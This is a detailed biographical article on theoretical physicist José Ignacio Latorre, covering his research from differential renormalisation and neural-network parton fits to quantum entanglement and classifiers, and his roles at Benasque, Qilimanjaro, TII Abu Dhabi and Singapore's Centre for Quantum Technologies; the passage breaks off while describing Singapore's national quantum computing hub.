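# José Ignacio Latorre: a career in theoretical physics, quantum computing and writing on the ethics of AI

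## Training and research in Barcelona: from particle physics to neural networks and quantum information

José Ignacio Latorre is a Spanish theoretical physicist who spent most of his career at the University of Barcelona, working first on elementary particles and later on quantum information. Since July 2020 he has directed the Centre for Quantum Technologies (CQT) in Singapore. The National University of Singapore, which hosts the centre, lists him as Provost's Chair Professor for 2024 to 2027. He wrote *Ética para máquinas* (Ethics for Machines), a 2019 book on the ethics of AI.

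### Education and posts

By his own account, Latorre took up physics on the advice of his Latin and Greek teacher. In an interview with CQT (2021), he recalled that he could not choose between physics and engineering because he did not understand the difference between science and technology. The teacher told him to learn the basics first and decide later. He had told much the same story to the newspaper *El Diario Vasco*, where Guillenea (2013) names the teacher as Madame Boyer and describes a second influence, a chemistry teacher called Grosche. Grosche once explained some quantum theory to the class, admitted to not understanding it, and hoped that one of the pupils would come back some day and explain it.

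Latorre completed a licentiate dissertation in 1983 and a doctoral thesis in October 1985, both on "sum rules" in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force that binds quarks into protons. A sum rule equates a weighted total over observed particles with a quantity that physicists can calculate from the theory, which lets them estimate properties, such as masses, that they cannot compute directly. The dates of Latorre's degrees come from the curriculum vitae of his supervisor, Pedro Pascual, in the Centro de Ciencias de Benasque Pedro Pascual's *Cursillos impartidos*.

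In a portrait of his teacher Pascual (1929–2006) in *El camino hacia la excelencia de la investigación en España*, Latorre (2009) writes that Pascual worked with Yoichiro Nambu in Chicago, campaigned for Spain to join international laboratories such as CERN, and turned to quantum information at the end of his life. Latorre, Pascual and Manuel Asorey of Zaragoza founded the Benasque science centre.

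The biographies list Latorre's posts after the doctorate in order but without dates. According to a speaker's biography at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, he was a Fulbright Fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a postdoctoral researcher at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, then associate professor at Barcelona and later full professor of theoretical physics. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, where he became chief researcher in quantum technology, describes the same two stays abroad. His publications give some indication of the dates. A paper of March 1992 carries his Barcelona address, and he signed the 2009 portrait of Pascual as full professor.

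### Differential renormalisation

Latorre's early research concerned quantum field theory, which describes elementary particles and their forces as excitations of fields. Physicists predict the outcome of a collision by adding up contributions from diagrams in which particles travel between points and interact there, summing over every possible position of those points. Many of these sums are infinite because the contributions grow without limit as two points approach each other. Renormalisation removes these infinities and relates results at different scales.

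The usual procedure has two stages. Physicists first alter the theory to make the sums finite, for instance by forbidding distances below some cut-off or by calculating in slightly fewer than four dimensions. They then add terms, called counterterms, to cancel whatever would become infinite when the alteration is undone. In 1992, Latorre and two MIT physicists, Daniel Freedman and Kenneth Johnson, published a way to skip both stages in "Differential regularization and renormalization: a new method of calculation in quantum field theory", in *Nuclear Physics B*. The entry on *differential renormalization* in nLab, a mathematics reference site, credits the concept to that paper.

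Their starting point, in the summary given by *Constrained Differential Renormalization*, is that the basic divergent diagrams are perfectly well defined as long as the points stay apart. Only the coincident points cause trouble. Take massless particles that interact four at a time. Two of them travelling between points a distance x apart contribute a term proportional to 1/x⁴. In four dimensions the volume of a thin shell at distance x grows as x³, so the total near zero behaves like the sum of 1/x, which is infinite. For every x other than zero, however, the following identity holds:

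1/x⁴ = −¼ □ [ ln(x²M²) / x² ]

Here □ is the sum of the second derivatives in the four directions, and M is a constant with units of mass. The function in square brackets also grows near zero, but slowly enough that its integral is finite. The method replaces the left side with the right side everywhere, including at zero, and then uses integration by parts to move the derivatives onto the smooth function that multiplies the expression. The infinity would appear in a boundary term at x = 0, which the method drops.

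The constant M is arbitrary. Changing it alters the right-hand side only at the point x = 0, and a small change in the strength of the interaction compensates exactly. The rule for how the interaction strength must vary with M is called a renormalisation group equation, so the method gives the relation between scales as well as the finite answer.

Dunne and Rius showed in *A Comment on the Relationship Between Differential and Dimensional Renormalization* that, for low-order diagrams in massless theories, differential renormalization gives the same finite results as the standard technique of varying the number of dimensions. The method therefore simplified calculations, by keeping them in four dimensions throughout, but did not produce new predictions. Haagensen and Latorre (1992) extended it to particles with mass in *Differential Renormalization of Massive Quantum Field Theories* and obtained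 compact formulas for two notoriously complicated diagrams. They also applied it to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, in *A Comprehensive Coordinate Space Renormalization of Quantum Electrodynamics to 2-Loop Order*. In 1994, Latorre and Xavier Vilasís-Cardona published a systematic version for all orders of approximation.

Differential renormalisation has a weakness in theories with symmetries. Each singular expression can introduce its own constant M, and physicists then have to adjust the constants so that the answer respects the symmetry. The "constrained" version of the method was designed to fix them in advance. Physicists still use differential renormalisation as a point of comparison. *Scalar Finite-Proper-Time Field Theory as a Complete-History Spectral Calculus* (2026) cites it to caution that finite answers alone are no evidence that nature has a shortest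 distance, since this method produces them without assuming one.

### Neural networks and the inside of the proton

In collisions, a fast proton behaves as a bundle of quarks and gluons. A parton distribution function gives the probability density of finding a quark or gluon with a given fraction x of the proton's momentum, and nearly every prediction for a proton collider depends on these functions. Physicists cannot compute them from first principles, so they have to infer them from data. This is difficult because a function has a value at every x, while experiments measure only a finite number of points, each with an error.

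Latorre began with an easier problem related to this one. *Neural Network Parametrization of Deep-Inelastic Structure Functions*, a 2002 paper by Stefano Forte, Lluís Garrido, Latorre and Andrea Piccione, dealt with the structure function F₂, which summarises how charged particles such as muons scatter off a proton. Experiments measure F₂ directly. It depends on x and on Q², which expresses how hard the collision was. The team used data from two experiments, NMC and BCDMS, which together provided 639 measurements for the proton and 542 for the deuteron (a proton bound to a neutron).

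Earlier fits had assumed a formula for F₂ with a few adjustable parameters. Forte and colleagues objected that this restricts the shapes the curve can take and introduces an error nobody can quantify. They also criticised the common practice of publishing an upper and a lower curve as an error band. Using the areas under those two curves as limits on the area under F₂ treats F₂ as too high everywhere or too low everywhere, which can greatly overstate the uncertainty.

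Neural networks removed the need for the fixed formula. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned until its outputs fit the data. The networks in the 2002 paper consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, subtracts a threshold, and passes the resulting number h through the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), which is nearly straight in the middle and flattens at both ends. The flattening allows layers of such units to approximate any continuous function. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the mismatch with the data, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

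A single trained network gives a curve but no estimate of its error. To get one, the team first made artificial copies of the whole data set, called replicas. If an experiment reports a value of 0.400 with a statistical error of 0.010 (invented numbers), one replica might hold 0.407 at that point and the next 0.391, with the random shifts drawn from a bell curve of the reported width. Some errors affect many points together, as when a wrongly calibrated beam energy moves all the measurements made with that beam. Within each replica, the team used the same random number to shift all of those measurements. The replicas therefore reproduce the correlations between errors as well as their sizes.

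The team then trained one network on each replica. At any x and Q², the average of the networks' outputs is the estimate of F₂, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. To find a derived quantity, such as the area under the curve, physicists compute it separately for each network and look at the spread of the results. This avoids the problem with the error band because each network is a complete curve.

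The number of replicas needed depends on the quantity being estimated. For the proton data, Forte and colleagues found that the average over 10 replicas matched the measured values to within 1.3 per cent, but the errors estimated from those replicas were off by 40 per cent on average. With 100 replicas the errors were off by 11 per cent, and with 1,000 by 4 per cent. Correlations between data points were harder still to estimate. The coefficients computed from 10 replicas agreed only loosely with the experimental ones (0.62, where 1 is a perfect match), and 1,000 replicas raised the agreement to 0.996.

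Ideally, the training would have taken account of all the errors and the correlations between them, but back-propagation converged poorly when the team tried to include the correlations. They trained the networks with the statistical errors alone and relied on the replicas to carry the shared errors through to the final spread. The networks could still improve on the precision of the individual experiments. Because F₂ is continuous, two measurements at neighbouring values of x and Q² measure nearly the same quantity, and a smooth curve through both has a smaller statistical error than either.

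The group that grew out of this work took the name NNPDF. The reference list of *Neural Network Parameterizations of Electromagnetic Nucleon Form Factors* (2010) names Latorre as a co-author of two early NNPDF papers, one from 2005 on the proton structure function and one from 2007 that applied the technique to a parton distribution for the first time. This was a large step because parton distributions are not measured directly, so researchers have to put each trial function through the equations of quantum chromodynamics before they can compare it with data. Biographies differ on Latorre's part in founding the group. *Kosmopolis 19* (2019), a festival page from the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB, says he created it, while CERN and the Technology Innovation Institute call him a founder. "A founder" is the safer description because every early paper had several authors.

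NNPDF is still active, and its method is recognisably that of 2002. Its current results belong to a family called NNPDF4.0, which *Parton distribution functions and theory parameters* (2026) reviews; they draw on electron–proton scattering and on many kinds of proton collision, including those that produce jets, top quarks and single photons. About five thousand data points now determine eight parton distributions, according to *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics Phenomenology at the LHC* (2026). Each distribution has the form

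x f(x) = A x^(1−α) (1−x)^β NN(x)

where NN is the output of the network and the factors in front control the behaviour as x approaches 0 and 1. *Interpreting Parton Distributions with Shapley Values* (2026), which gives this formula, also sets out the quantity that training minimises. It now contains the full set of links between experimental errors, the ingredient that the 2002 team had to leave out.

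A neural network does not impose a formula, but someone must choose how many layers it has, how fast it trains and when training stops. These choices, called hyperparameters, limit the functions it can reach, so the early papers' description of the method as "unbiased" needs some qualification. NNPDF partly addresses this with closure tests, in which physicists invent a "true" distribution, generate artificial data from it and check whether the fit recovers it within the stated uncertainty. An automated search also selects the hyperparameters. *Hyperoptimisation algorithm for the next generation of PDF determinations* (2026) presents a new version of that search, which scores a whole ensemble of networks at a time and does not reward artificially large uncertainties. The collaboration will use it in its future fits.

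### Entanglement at a critical point

Latorre's publications on neural networks and quantum information overlap more than CQT's short account of his career suggests, which puts the neural networks first. Academic Tree's *Pedro Pascual* page lists work by Latorre and Pascual on light mesons from 1997 and a 1998 paper by Latorre, Pascual and Rolf Tarrach, another of Pascual's doctoral students, on the most efficient way to measure a quantum state. Latorre had therefore begun moving into quantum information, with his old supervisor, four years before the structure function paper.

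The unit of quantum information is the qubit, a two-state quantum system that can be in a superposition of both states, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The squares of the sizes of α and β are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. Entanglement is a quantum correlation in which the state of a system cannot be written as separate states of its parts. In the two-qubit state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, for example, measuring either qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, but the two results always agree.

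Physicists measure the entanglement between one part of a system and the rest by the entropy S = −Tr(ρ log₂ ρ), where ρ describes the part alone. The entropy is zero when the part has a definite state of its own, one bit for either qubit of the pair above, and at most L bits for a block of L qubits.

In *Entanglement in Quantum Critical Phenomena* (2003), Vidal, Latorre, Enrique Rico and Alexei Kitaev applied this measure to chains of spins. A spin chain is a line of qubits in which each one interacts with its neighbours and, in many models, with an external magnetic field. At a critical value of the field, the chain's lowest-energy state can change character, even at zero temperature. This is a quantum phase transition, and at the critical value the spins are correlated over all distances. The four physicists asked how strongly a block of L neighbouring spins is entangled with the rest of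 an infinite chain.

At the critical point the entropy grows with the logarithm of the block's length:

S ≈ (c/3) log₂ L

plus a constant that depends on the details of the chain. The number c is the central charge. It comes from conformal field theory, the theory of systems that look the same at every magnification, and it labels the class to which a phase transition belongs; loosely, it counts the independent kinds of long-range fluctuation. Chains with quite different microscopic forces share the same c if their transitions are of the same class.

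For the Ising chain, the simplest model with such a transition, c = 1/2 and the formula becomes S ≈ (1/6) log₂ L plus a constant. A block of 16 spins has log₂ L = 4 and a block of 256 spins has log₂ L = 8, so the larger block has 4/6, or about 0.67, bits more entanglement. That is a very small increase for a block sixteen times as long, which could in principle hold 240 more bits. Each further doubling adds another sixth of a bit, without limit. Away from the critical point, S levels off once the block is longer than the distance over which the spins are correlated.

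The evidence in 2003 was numerical. As *Quantum spin chains and random matrix theory* (2014) recounts, the team found the lowest-energy states of two families of chains by known exact methods and calculated the entropies by computer. Pasquale Calabrese and John Cardy, and separately Vladimir Korepin, later derived the logarithm from conformal field theory for a broad range of critical chains. In their longer follow-up, *Ground state entanglement in quantum spin chains*, Latorre, Rico and Vidal pointed out that the logarithm matched earlier results for a "geometric entropy" in continuous field theories. Their work added the link between those results and the entanglement of actual spin chains.

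The link helped explain why a popular computing method, the density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), sometimes failed. DMRG simulates a chain by keeping only a limited number m of states for each block, and m states can carry at most log₂ m bits of entanglement. Away from a critical point the entropy levels off, so a fixed m is enough for a chain of any length. At a critical point m has to keep growing with the block, or accuracy deteriorates. The problem is much worse in two or three dimensions, where, according to earlier calculations, the entropy grows in proportion to the block's boundary whether or not the system is critical, and the number of states required rises exponentially with the block's width.

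The follow-up paper also connects this work with Latorre's first subject. A theorem about renormalisation in two dimensions (one of space and one of time) states that c can only decrease from a fine description of a system to a coarser one. Since c also fixes how fast entanglement grows, the paper restates the theorem as a loss of entanglement under renormalisation.

Several people around this work later worked on the problem it had identified. Guifré Vidal, who took his doctorate under Tarrach, became one of the main developers of tensor networks, which store a quantum state as a network of small tables of numbers, taking advantage of the limited entanglement in most low-energy states. Román Orús, Latorre's own student, received his doctorate in 2006 for a thesis on entanglement, phase transitions and quantum algorithms. Two years later Orús, Vidal and three others published a tensor network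 method for infinite two-dimensional systems, where DMRG breaks down. Orús later co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that now uses tensor networks to compress large language models. Latorre told Guillenea in 2013 that he had directed twelve theses and that his doctoral students were among the greatest satisfactions of his life.

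## Founding a science centre and building quantum computers: Benasque, Barcelona and Abu Dhabi

### The Benasque science centre

Latorre's longest commitment outside his own research is the Centro de Ciencias de Benasque Pedro Pascual, a venue for scientific meetings in a village in the Spanish Pyrenees. He co-founded it in 1994 with three others, according to the centre's *History*. His former supervisor, Pedro Pascual, was the director, Latorre and Manuel Asorey were the coordinators, and the fourth founder was José Marión, the mayor of Benasque. The Centre for Quantum Technologies (2020) called Latorre "the founder" when it announced his appointment as its director, while a staff profile at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, *Prof. Dr José Ignacio Latorre*, calls him "a founder".

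The centre's activity report, *Memoria 2020* (2025), dates its origin to 1995, when the three physicists held a meeting in the village primary school. One of the two dates probably marks the decision to create the centre, and the other the first meeting.

Pascual was an organiser of Spanish science as well as a theorist. According to SEBBM (2009), the magazine of Spain's biochemistry society, he worked with companies such as the electricity firm Iberdrola to create visiting professorships and research prizes. The *Obituary* page of the Centro de Ciencias de Benasque Pedro Pascual gives his dates as 1934 to 2006. The centre keeps his archive, so 1934 is more likely to be right than the birth year of 1929 that appears elsewhere.

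The founders took the Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado as their model. Benasque offered participants a desk and a computer account and scheduled at most two talks a day, instead of filling the day with talks as ordinary conferences do, so that they had time for discussion and their own work. In the early years the classrooms served as offices and the gymnasium as a computer room. Any group of scientists can propose a meeting on a subject of its choice. If the Centro de Ciencias de Benasque Pedro Pascual approves the proposal, its staff run the web pages, process applications and book the hotels. The centre also hosts schools for students. One in October 2025 brought more than 90 doctoral students in particle physics to the village, according to IFIC's *High energies in the high mountains* (2025).

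A non-profit foundation has run the centre since 1999. In 2006 the Spanish science ministry and the national research council, CSIC, joined its board. The board named the centre after Pascual, who died that November, and made Latorre managing director and Asorey coordinating director. It also approved a new building of 1,800 square metres, which the science minister opened in July 2009. CSIC paid €2.8 million of the building's €3.1 million cost. Latorre and Asorey exchanged titles in 2018, and the board confirmed both in their posts in 2024. Latorre was still coordinating director in June 2025, five years after moving to Singapore.

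By then the centre had held 286 meetings with 18,202 participants from 80 countries, including eight Nobel laureates, according to its report. The count of meetings is approximate, since the centre's website gives 265 up to the end of 2022, which would leave only 21 for the next two and a half years, yet the report lists 29 for 2025 alone. Of the 15,723 participants up to 2022, just over a third came from Spanish institutions, with Germany and the United States next.

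Only seven people work at the centre all year, despite that volume of visitors. In 2024 it took in about €629,000, of which the public bodies on its board contributed €135,000 under their regular agreements, so most of its income depends on meetings. In 2020 the pandemic stopped most of them, including one on entanglement that Latorre was to organise with three colleagues, and the centre lost €49,000. It has run a surplus every year since 2022.

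### The Quantic group and data re-uploading

In Barcelona, Latorre turned from the theory of quantum information to building a quantum computer. By 2019 he was leading Quantic, a group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) that, according to CCCB (2019), was to build the computer there. A year later, the Centre for Quantum Technologies described the goal as the first quantum processor in Spain. Latorre left for Singapore before BSC had a quantum computer, and the machines it now runs came from Qilimanjaro, a company he had co-founded.

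The group also worked on algorithms for machines with very few qubits. In *Data re-uploading for a universal quantum classifier*, Pérez-Salinas, Cervera-Lierta and colleagues (2019) concluded that a single qubit is enough to sort data into classes, provided the data are entered several times.

The state of a qubit can be pictured as a point on a sphere, with |0⟩ at the north pole and |1⟩ at the south pole. Every operation on a single qubit rotates this sphere. The obvious way to classify a data point x works only for trivial patterns. It uses the coordinates of x to set the angles of one rotation, applies a second rotation adjusted by training, and measures the result. The second rotation turns the whole sphere rigidly, so it cannot separate points that the first has placed side by side.

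A neural network avoids the problem because each of its neurons receives its own copy of the input. A quantum computer cannot copy an unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. But the data here are ordinary numbers, which a conventional computer can supply as often as needed. The circuit therefore alternates between loading the data and processing them. In its compact form, one rotation does both jobs in each layer:

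L(i) = U(θᵢ + wᵢ∘x)

Here U is a rotation set by three angles, each equal to an adjustable offset θ plus an adjustable weight w times one coordinate of x. The qubit starts in |0⟩ and passes through layers 1 to N. The rotations are about different axes, so each new layer makes the qubit's final position a more complicated function of x. If they all shared one axis, their angles would add up and the extra layers would achieve nothing.

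Each class has a target state on the sphere. With two classes, the targets are opposite poles; with four, they are the corners of a tetrahedron, which are as far apart as four points on the sphere can be. For each training example, the circuit's error is 1 − F, where F is the overlap between the final state and the correct target, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are opposite. A conventional optimisation program adds up the errors and adjusts the offsets and weights to reduce the total. The team found that a second version of the error, which also includes the overlaps with the wrong targets, worked better.

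In the simplest test, the classifier had to decide whether a point in a square lay inside a circle that covered half the area. The team trained it on 200 random points and tested it on 4,000 others. With one layer it could only cut the square in two, which was no better than guessing. With two layers and 12 adjustable numbers it found the circular shape. The other tests used three circles of different sizes (four classes), a ring (three classes) and a sphere in four dimensions. These are the shares of test points that a single qubit classified correctly with the better error measure:

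| Problem | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Three circles | 75% | 76% | 78% | 92% |
| Ring | 43% | 76% | 68% | 93% |
| Four-dimensional sphere | 87% | 87% | 89% | 96% |

On the ring, accuracy fell when the team added a third layer. A deeper circuit can represent everything a shallower one can, so the problem was in the training. The optimiser had become stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The team expected this to happen more often as layers and parameters were added.

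The accuracy figures for the four-dimensional sphere are less impressive than they look. Pérez-Salinas and colleagues state that the sphere fills half of the space, but the radius they give means it fills only an eighth (a volume of 2 out of 16). A classifier that labelled every point "outside" would therefore be right 87.5 per cent of the time, which is about what the shallow circuits achieved. The deeper circuits did learn the shape, but the baseline for judging them is much higher than the paper implies.

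The claim of universality in the title rests on an analogy with neural networks, which can approximate any continuous function. Layers correspond to neurons, w to their weights and θ to their thresholds. The analogy makes universality plausible, and the paper's conclusion is only that the model "seems to be universal".

A single qubit offers no advantage over conventional computing, as the paper states. An ordinary computer can simulate one qubit exactly, and the team's results came from such simulations. The classifier performed about as well as a small neural network of 100 neurons, which ran largely on a software library's default settings. On the three circles it scored 91 per cent against the network's 88. Any advantage would have to come from using several entangled qubits. On the four-dimensional sphere, four qubits with two layers reached 98 per cent when the circuit entangled them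 and 90 per cent when it did not. Entanglement therefore made the circuit more efficient, but four qubits are still easy to simulate. The method's practical value is that a machine with few qubits can use more layers instead. Xanadu, a quantum computing company, had written a tutorial on the classifier by the time the final version of the paper appeared.

### Qilimanjaro Quantum Tech

Latorre co-founded Qilimanjaro in 2019 as a spin-off of the University of Barcelona, BSC and the high-energy physics institute IFAE. His co-founders were the physicists Pol Forn-Díaz of IFAE and Artur Garcia of BSC, along with Víctor Canivell and Jordi Blasco, who had backgrounds in computing and company mergers. In IFAE's announcement, *Qilimanjaro Quantum Tech, the spin-off of the UB* (2020), Latorre said the company wanted to build quantum computers in the long term and meanwhile sell quantum algorithms to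 other firms. It already had two contracts with international clients, together worth over €3 million.

Forn-Díaz said in the same announcement that Qilimanjaro's hardware would differ from its competitors' by using adiabatic quantum computing. Most quantum computers are gate-based, or "digital". They carry out a program as a sequence of separate operations on one or two qubits at a time, as in the data re-uploading circuit, and in principle they can run any quantum algorithm. The operators of an adiabatic, or "analog", machine instead encode a problem in the forces between the qubits, so that the arrangement with the lowest energy is the answer.

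Suppose that three people who all dislike one another have to share two rooms. Give each person a number z, which is +1 for one room and −1 for the other, and define the energy as

E = z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃

If all three are in the same room, E = 3. If one of them is alone, E = −1, which is the lowest and best possible value. The problem can be solved without a computer for three people, but the number of arrangements doubles with each person added. Many problems in logistics and finance take this form.

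The machine does not search through the arrangements one by one. It begins with simple forces whose lowest-energy state is known and easy to prepare, and then gradually replaces them with the forces that encode the problem:

H(s) = (1 − s) H_start + s H_problem, with s rising from 0 to 1

Here H describes the energy of the whole system. If it changes slowly enough, the qubits stay in the lowest-energy state and end in a state that encodes the answer. The smaller the gap between the lowest energy and the next one up, the slower the change must be. The gap can become very small near a quantum phase transition, like those in the spin chains that Latorre had studied, so a hard problem may take impractically long. A quantum annealer is a less exact version of this machine. It operates with some heat and makes the change faster than the ideal process would, and its users repeat the run many times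 and keep the best result.

An analog machine may do something useful before gate-based machines have enough reliable qubits, but it suits a narrower range of problems, and the standard methods of correcting errors do not carry over easily. Qilimanjaro builds its analog chips from superconducting flux qubits, according to Eventbrite's company profile *Qilimanjaro Quantum Tech*. These qubits are tiny loops in which current can circulate in either direction.

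The company has nevertheless supplied machines of both types. Its first delivery to BSC, under a government programme called Quantum Spain, was a digital chip made by another firm, QuantWare. IFAE's *Successful first delivery for the Quantum Spain project* (2023) describes it as the first of seven planned chips, the last of which was to have 30 qubits. Qilimanjaro and the technology company GMV installed a digital system at BSC in 2025. Qilimanjaro's own analog computer followed in May 2026, as The Quantum Insider's *Qilimanjaro Inaugurates an Analog Quantum Computer at Barcelona Supercomputing Center* (2026) reports. It was the first milestone of an €8.5 million contract that the European supercomputing body EuroHPC co-finances. Both machines work alongside BSC's supercomputer, MareNostrum 5. The company thus achieved, six or seven years later, what Latorre's group had set out to do at BSC.

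By September 2026 Qilimanjaro had built eight quantum computers, according to González's (2026) report for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, *Marta P. Estarellas, CEO de Qilimanjaro Tech*. The company claims more than €19 million in sales since it began, in a profile on the investors' site EuroQuity, *Qilimanjaro Quantum Tech*, which also lists a €2.5 million European grant from 2023.

Much of Qilimanjaro's capital is public. SETT, the Spanish state's technology investment company, put €1 million into an early funding round, according to Capital Riesgo's *SETT reinforces its commitment to quantum computing*. In October 2026 it added €9.6 million, and the defence and technology group Indra invested €10 million. Evertiq's *Qilimanjaro announces €20 million first close of its Series A* (2026) describes these two investments as the first part of a round that the company expects to complete by the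 end of the year. Indra's investment is a loan that can later be converted into shares, according to VIA Empresa's *Qilimanjaro, l'empresa de moda en tecnologies de frontera* (2026).

Latorre does not appear to help run the company today. Its chief executive is Marta P. Estarellas, who joined as head of technology. *Qilimanjaro Quantum Tech*, a profile in the business directory Craft, lists Canivell as president, Forn-Díaz as vice-president of hardware and Blasco as a board member. It does not name Latorre, but the list is incomplete. The Org's *Dr. José Ignacio Latorre* gives him only the title of co-founder. He may still own shares, which these profiles would not show.

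Qilimanjaro is the only one of his companies that can be identified with confidence. In 2020 the Centre for Quantum Technologies credited him with creating three start-ups but did not name them, and his TII profile mentions only "a number of start-ups" and a university spin-off.

### The Quantum Research Centre in Abu Dhabi

TII, the applied research arm of a government council in Abu Dhabi, formed its Quantum Research Centre in partnership with Qilimanjaro, according to Computer Weekly. Latorre became the centre's chief researcher, on leave from his Barcelona professorship. The Org dates his appointment to February 2020, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TII Launches Cloud Access to Homegrown Quantum Processors* dates the centre to May 2020. The earlier appointment would make sense if he was hired to set up the centre, but the February date comes only from The Org. From July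 2020 he held the post alongside his directorship in Singapore.

In March 2021, TII (2021) announced that Latorre's team would build a quantum computer in Abu Dhabi with researchers from Qilimanjaro. It did not mention that he had co-founded the company. The machine was to use superconducting qubits, as Google and IBM do, and Latorre considered this technology the best suited to scaling up. The team would first equip a laboratory and a clean room, then make and test individual qubits. He expected the first simple chips "Made in Abu Dhabi" by the end of the summer.

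That August, a cryostat arrived from Finland in about 300 parts. This is the refrigerator that a superconducting quantum computer needs to work. It uses a mixture of helium isotopes to cool a chip in stages to 10 millikelvin, a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, where heat hardly disturbs the qubits. TII (2021) celebrated the "unboxing of the region's first-ever quantum computer", but the cryostat came without a processor and could not compute anything on its own.

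The processors came later. TII now operates several, with between 5 and 25 qubits, and its partners can use them over the internet. Some of the chips were made in TII's own laboratory, according to Zawya's *TII launches cloud service providing access to in-house quantum processing units*. Those chips keep their quantum states up to ten times longer than the institute's first generation did. The manufacturer SpinQ supplied others, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *UAE's TII Partners with SpinQ*. In October 2025, TII also introduced Manarat, control electronics of its own design (TII, 2025). An ordinary computer can easily simulate a 25-qubit machine, so the machine's value is in research and training.

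Users reach the processors through Qibo, an open-source software framework. They can run a quantum circuit on a simulator or a real chip without rewriting it for each device. Qibo also handles programs that exchange results between a quantum processor and a conventional one. The data re-uploading classifier is one such program, since a conventional optimiser sets its angles. Zawya calls Qibo TII's framework, whereas IFAE credited it to Qilimanjaro in 2023. TII and Qilimanjaro collaborate closely, which may explain the double attribution.

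Whether Abu Dhabi had the first quantum computer in the Arab world depends on what counts as a computer and how the region is defined. TII's brochure *Driving quantum advantage* (2023) refers to "the first quantum computer in the region", meaning the Middle East and North Africa. Inside Quantum Technology's *Abu Dhabi Unboxes the Middle East's First Quantum Computer* relays a newspaper report that described the cryostat this way. Qilimanjaro claims only to have delivered the first quantum computer in the United Arab Emirates, which fits the record of the project. The claim for the whole Arab world is plausible, but it rests on TII's own statements, and the 2021 announcements do not mention a processor running a program. The claim for the Middle East is harder to defend because Israel has its own quantum laboratories and companies.

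Latorre no longer heads the centre, which had grown to nearly 100 people under his leadership. In March 2025, TII named Leandro Aolita, until then head of its quantum algorithms group, as acting chief researcher and said that Latorre would remain as an external adviser (TII, 2025). Aolita has since become chief researcher, although Latorre's profile on the institute's website still gives his old title.

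## Directing Singapore's Centre for Quantum Technologies

### Appointment and aims

Singapore's National Research Foundation and Ministry of Education set up the Centre for Quantum Technologies (CQT) in 2007 as the country's first Research Centre of Excellence, a type of university institute with long-term public funding. Its founding director, Artur Ekert, is one of the inventors of quantum cryptography, which uses quantum states to share secret keys in a way that exposes eavesdroppers. By June 2020, according to the centre, it had about 180 staff and students and had published more than 2,000 papers. Its 24 principal investigators each led their own research.

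Latorre had been a visiting professor at the centre since 2013. NUS chose him as director through an international search after Ekert asked to hand over the post. He started on 27 July 2020, while still leading TII's quantum centre in Abu Dhabi.

In an April 2021 interview with CQT, Latorre said that the centre should be "a little bit bigger" and well funded, and should keep doing both curiosity-driven and applied research. He wanted more doctoral students, one more line of experimental work and probably another of theory, and he wanted the teams to collaborate instead of competing. Having been involved in three start-ups, he thought it naive to expect laboratory ideas to become products quickly. He compared the way from idea to business to a desert whose first kilometres scientists have to cross alone. He recommended working through the Quantum Engineering Programme, a government scheme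 that funds research on problems set by industry.

### From university centre to national centre

CQT's most urgent problem was funding. Singapore funds a Research Centre of Excellence for at most 15 years, and CQT reached that limit in December 2022. In his letter for the centre's 2022 annual report, Latorre wrote that it had a two-year bridging grant and was helping to shape a national quantum strategy that would determine its future. The grant was worth S$25 million.

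The government announced the strategy in May 2024, with close to S$300 million over five years (Centre for Quantum Technologies, *Singapore announces National Quantum Strategy*, 2024). The money funds the whole national programme, including engineering projects, company partnerships and scholarships for up to 100 doctoral and 100 master's students. CQT's share is not public. Under the strategy, CQT became a national centre at the start of 2025. NUS still hosts it, but it now has nodes at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), the Singapore University of Technology and Design and A*STAR, the government's research agency.

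The government decided to make CQT a national centre. Ling Keok Tong, head of the National Quantum Office, which runs the strategy, explained the reasoning in Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore's quantum leap*. Singapore has a limited pool of researchers, and Ling's office wanted those at different institutions to work as one group. Latorre contributed to the plans and then had to carry out CQT's part.

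The centre has grown since 2020, but by how much depends on who counts as a member. QIP's *About CQT*, a page for a conference that CQT will host in February 2027, lists over 30 research groups and some 340 staff, students and affiliates. The National University of Singapore's *Project Manager (Quantum Algorithms & Software Applications)*, an August 2026 job advertisement, gives the figure as "some 200 staff and students". Affiliates at the other institutions probably account for most of the difference. If so, the core staff and student body has grown by only about a tenth under Latorre, and most of the expansion has come from adding groups elsewhere in Singapore.

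The Centre for Quantum Technologies (CQT) took in five new groups in April and May 2025, all at its partner institutions, according to its *CQT expands national footprint with new appointments* (2025). Johnson Goh, for example, builds solid-state qubits at A*STAR and kept his main post there. Goh and Young-Wook Cho, who works on photonic components, lead experimental groups, and the other three do mainly theoretical work. Latorre had asked for one new experimental line and perhaps one theoretical line, so on this measure the centre has exceeded his aims.

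Student numbers have risen too. CQT had produced 100 PhD graduates by the end of 2022, its fifteenth year, and had another 84 enrolled. In July 2026 it congratulated 26 graduates of that year, although this number may include master's students.

The centre's scientific results are harder to credit to a director. Its best-known recent success is an atomic clock based on trapped lutetium ions, which Murray Barrett's group described in *Nature* in September 2026. The group measured the clock's frequency with the lowest uncertainty yet reported for any clock. According to the centre's *CQTians win awards from the Institute of Physics Singapore* (2026), the result came from more than a decade of work, so the project began well before Latorre took over.

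### The computing hub and the processor initiative

Latorre's national responsibilities have been in quantum computing. In May 2022 the Quantum Engineering Programme launched three national platforms with a combined S$23.5 million in funding. One was the National Quantum Computing Hub (NQCH), with Latorre as lead investigator. CQT runs the hub jointly with A*STAR's Institute of High Performance Computing and the National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC).

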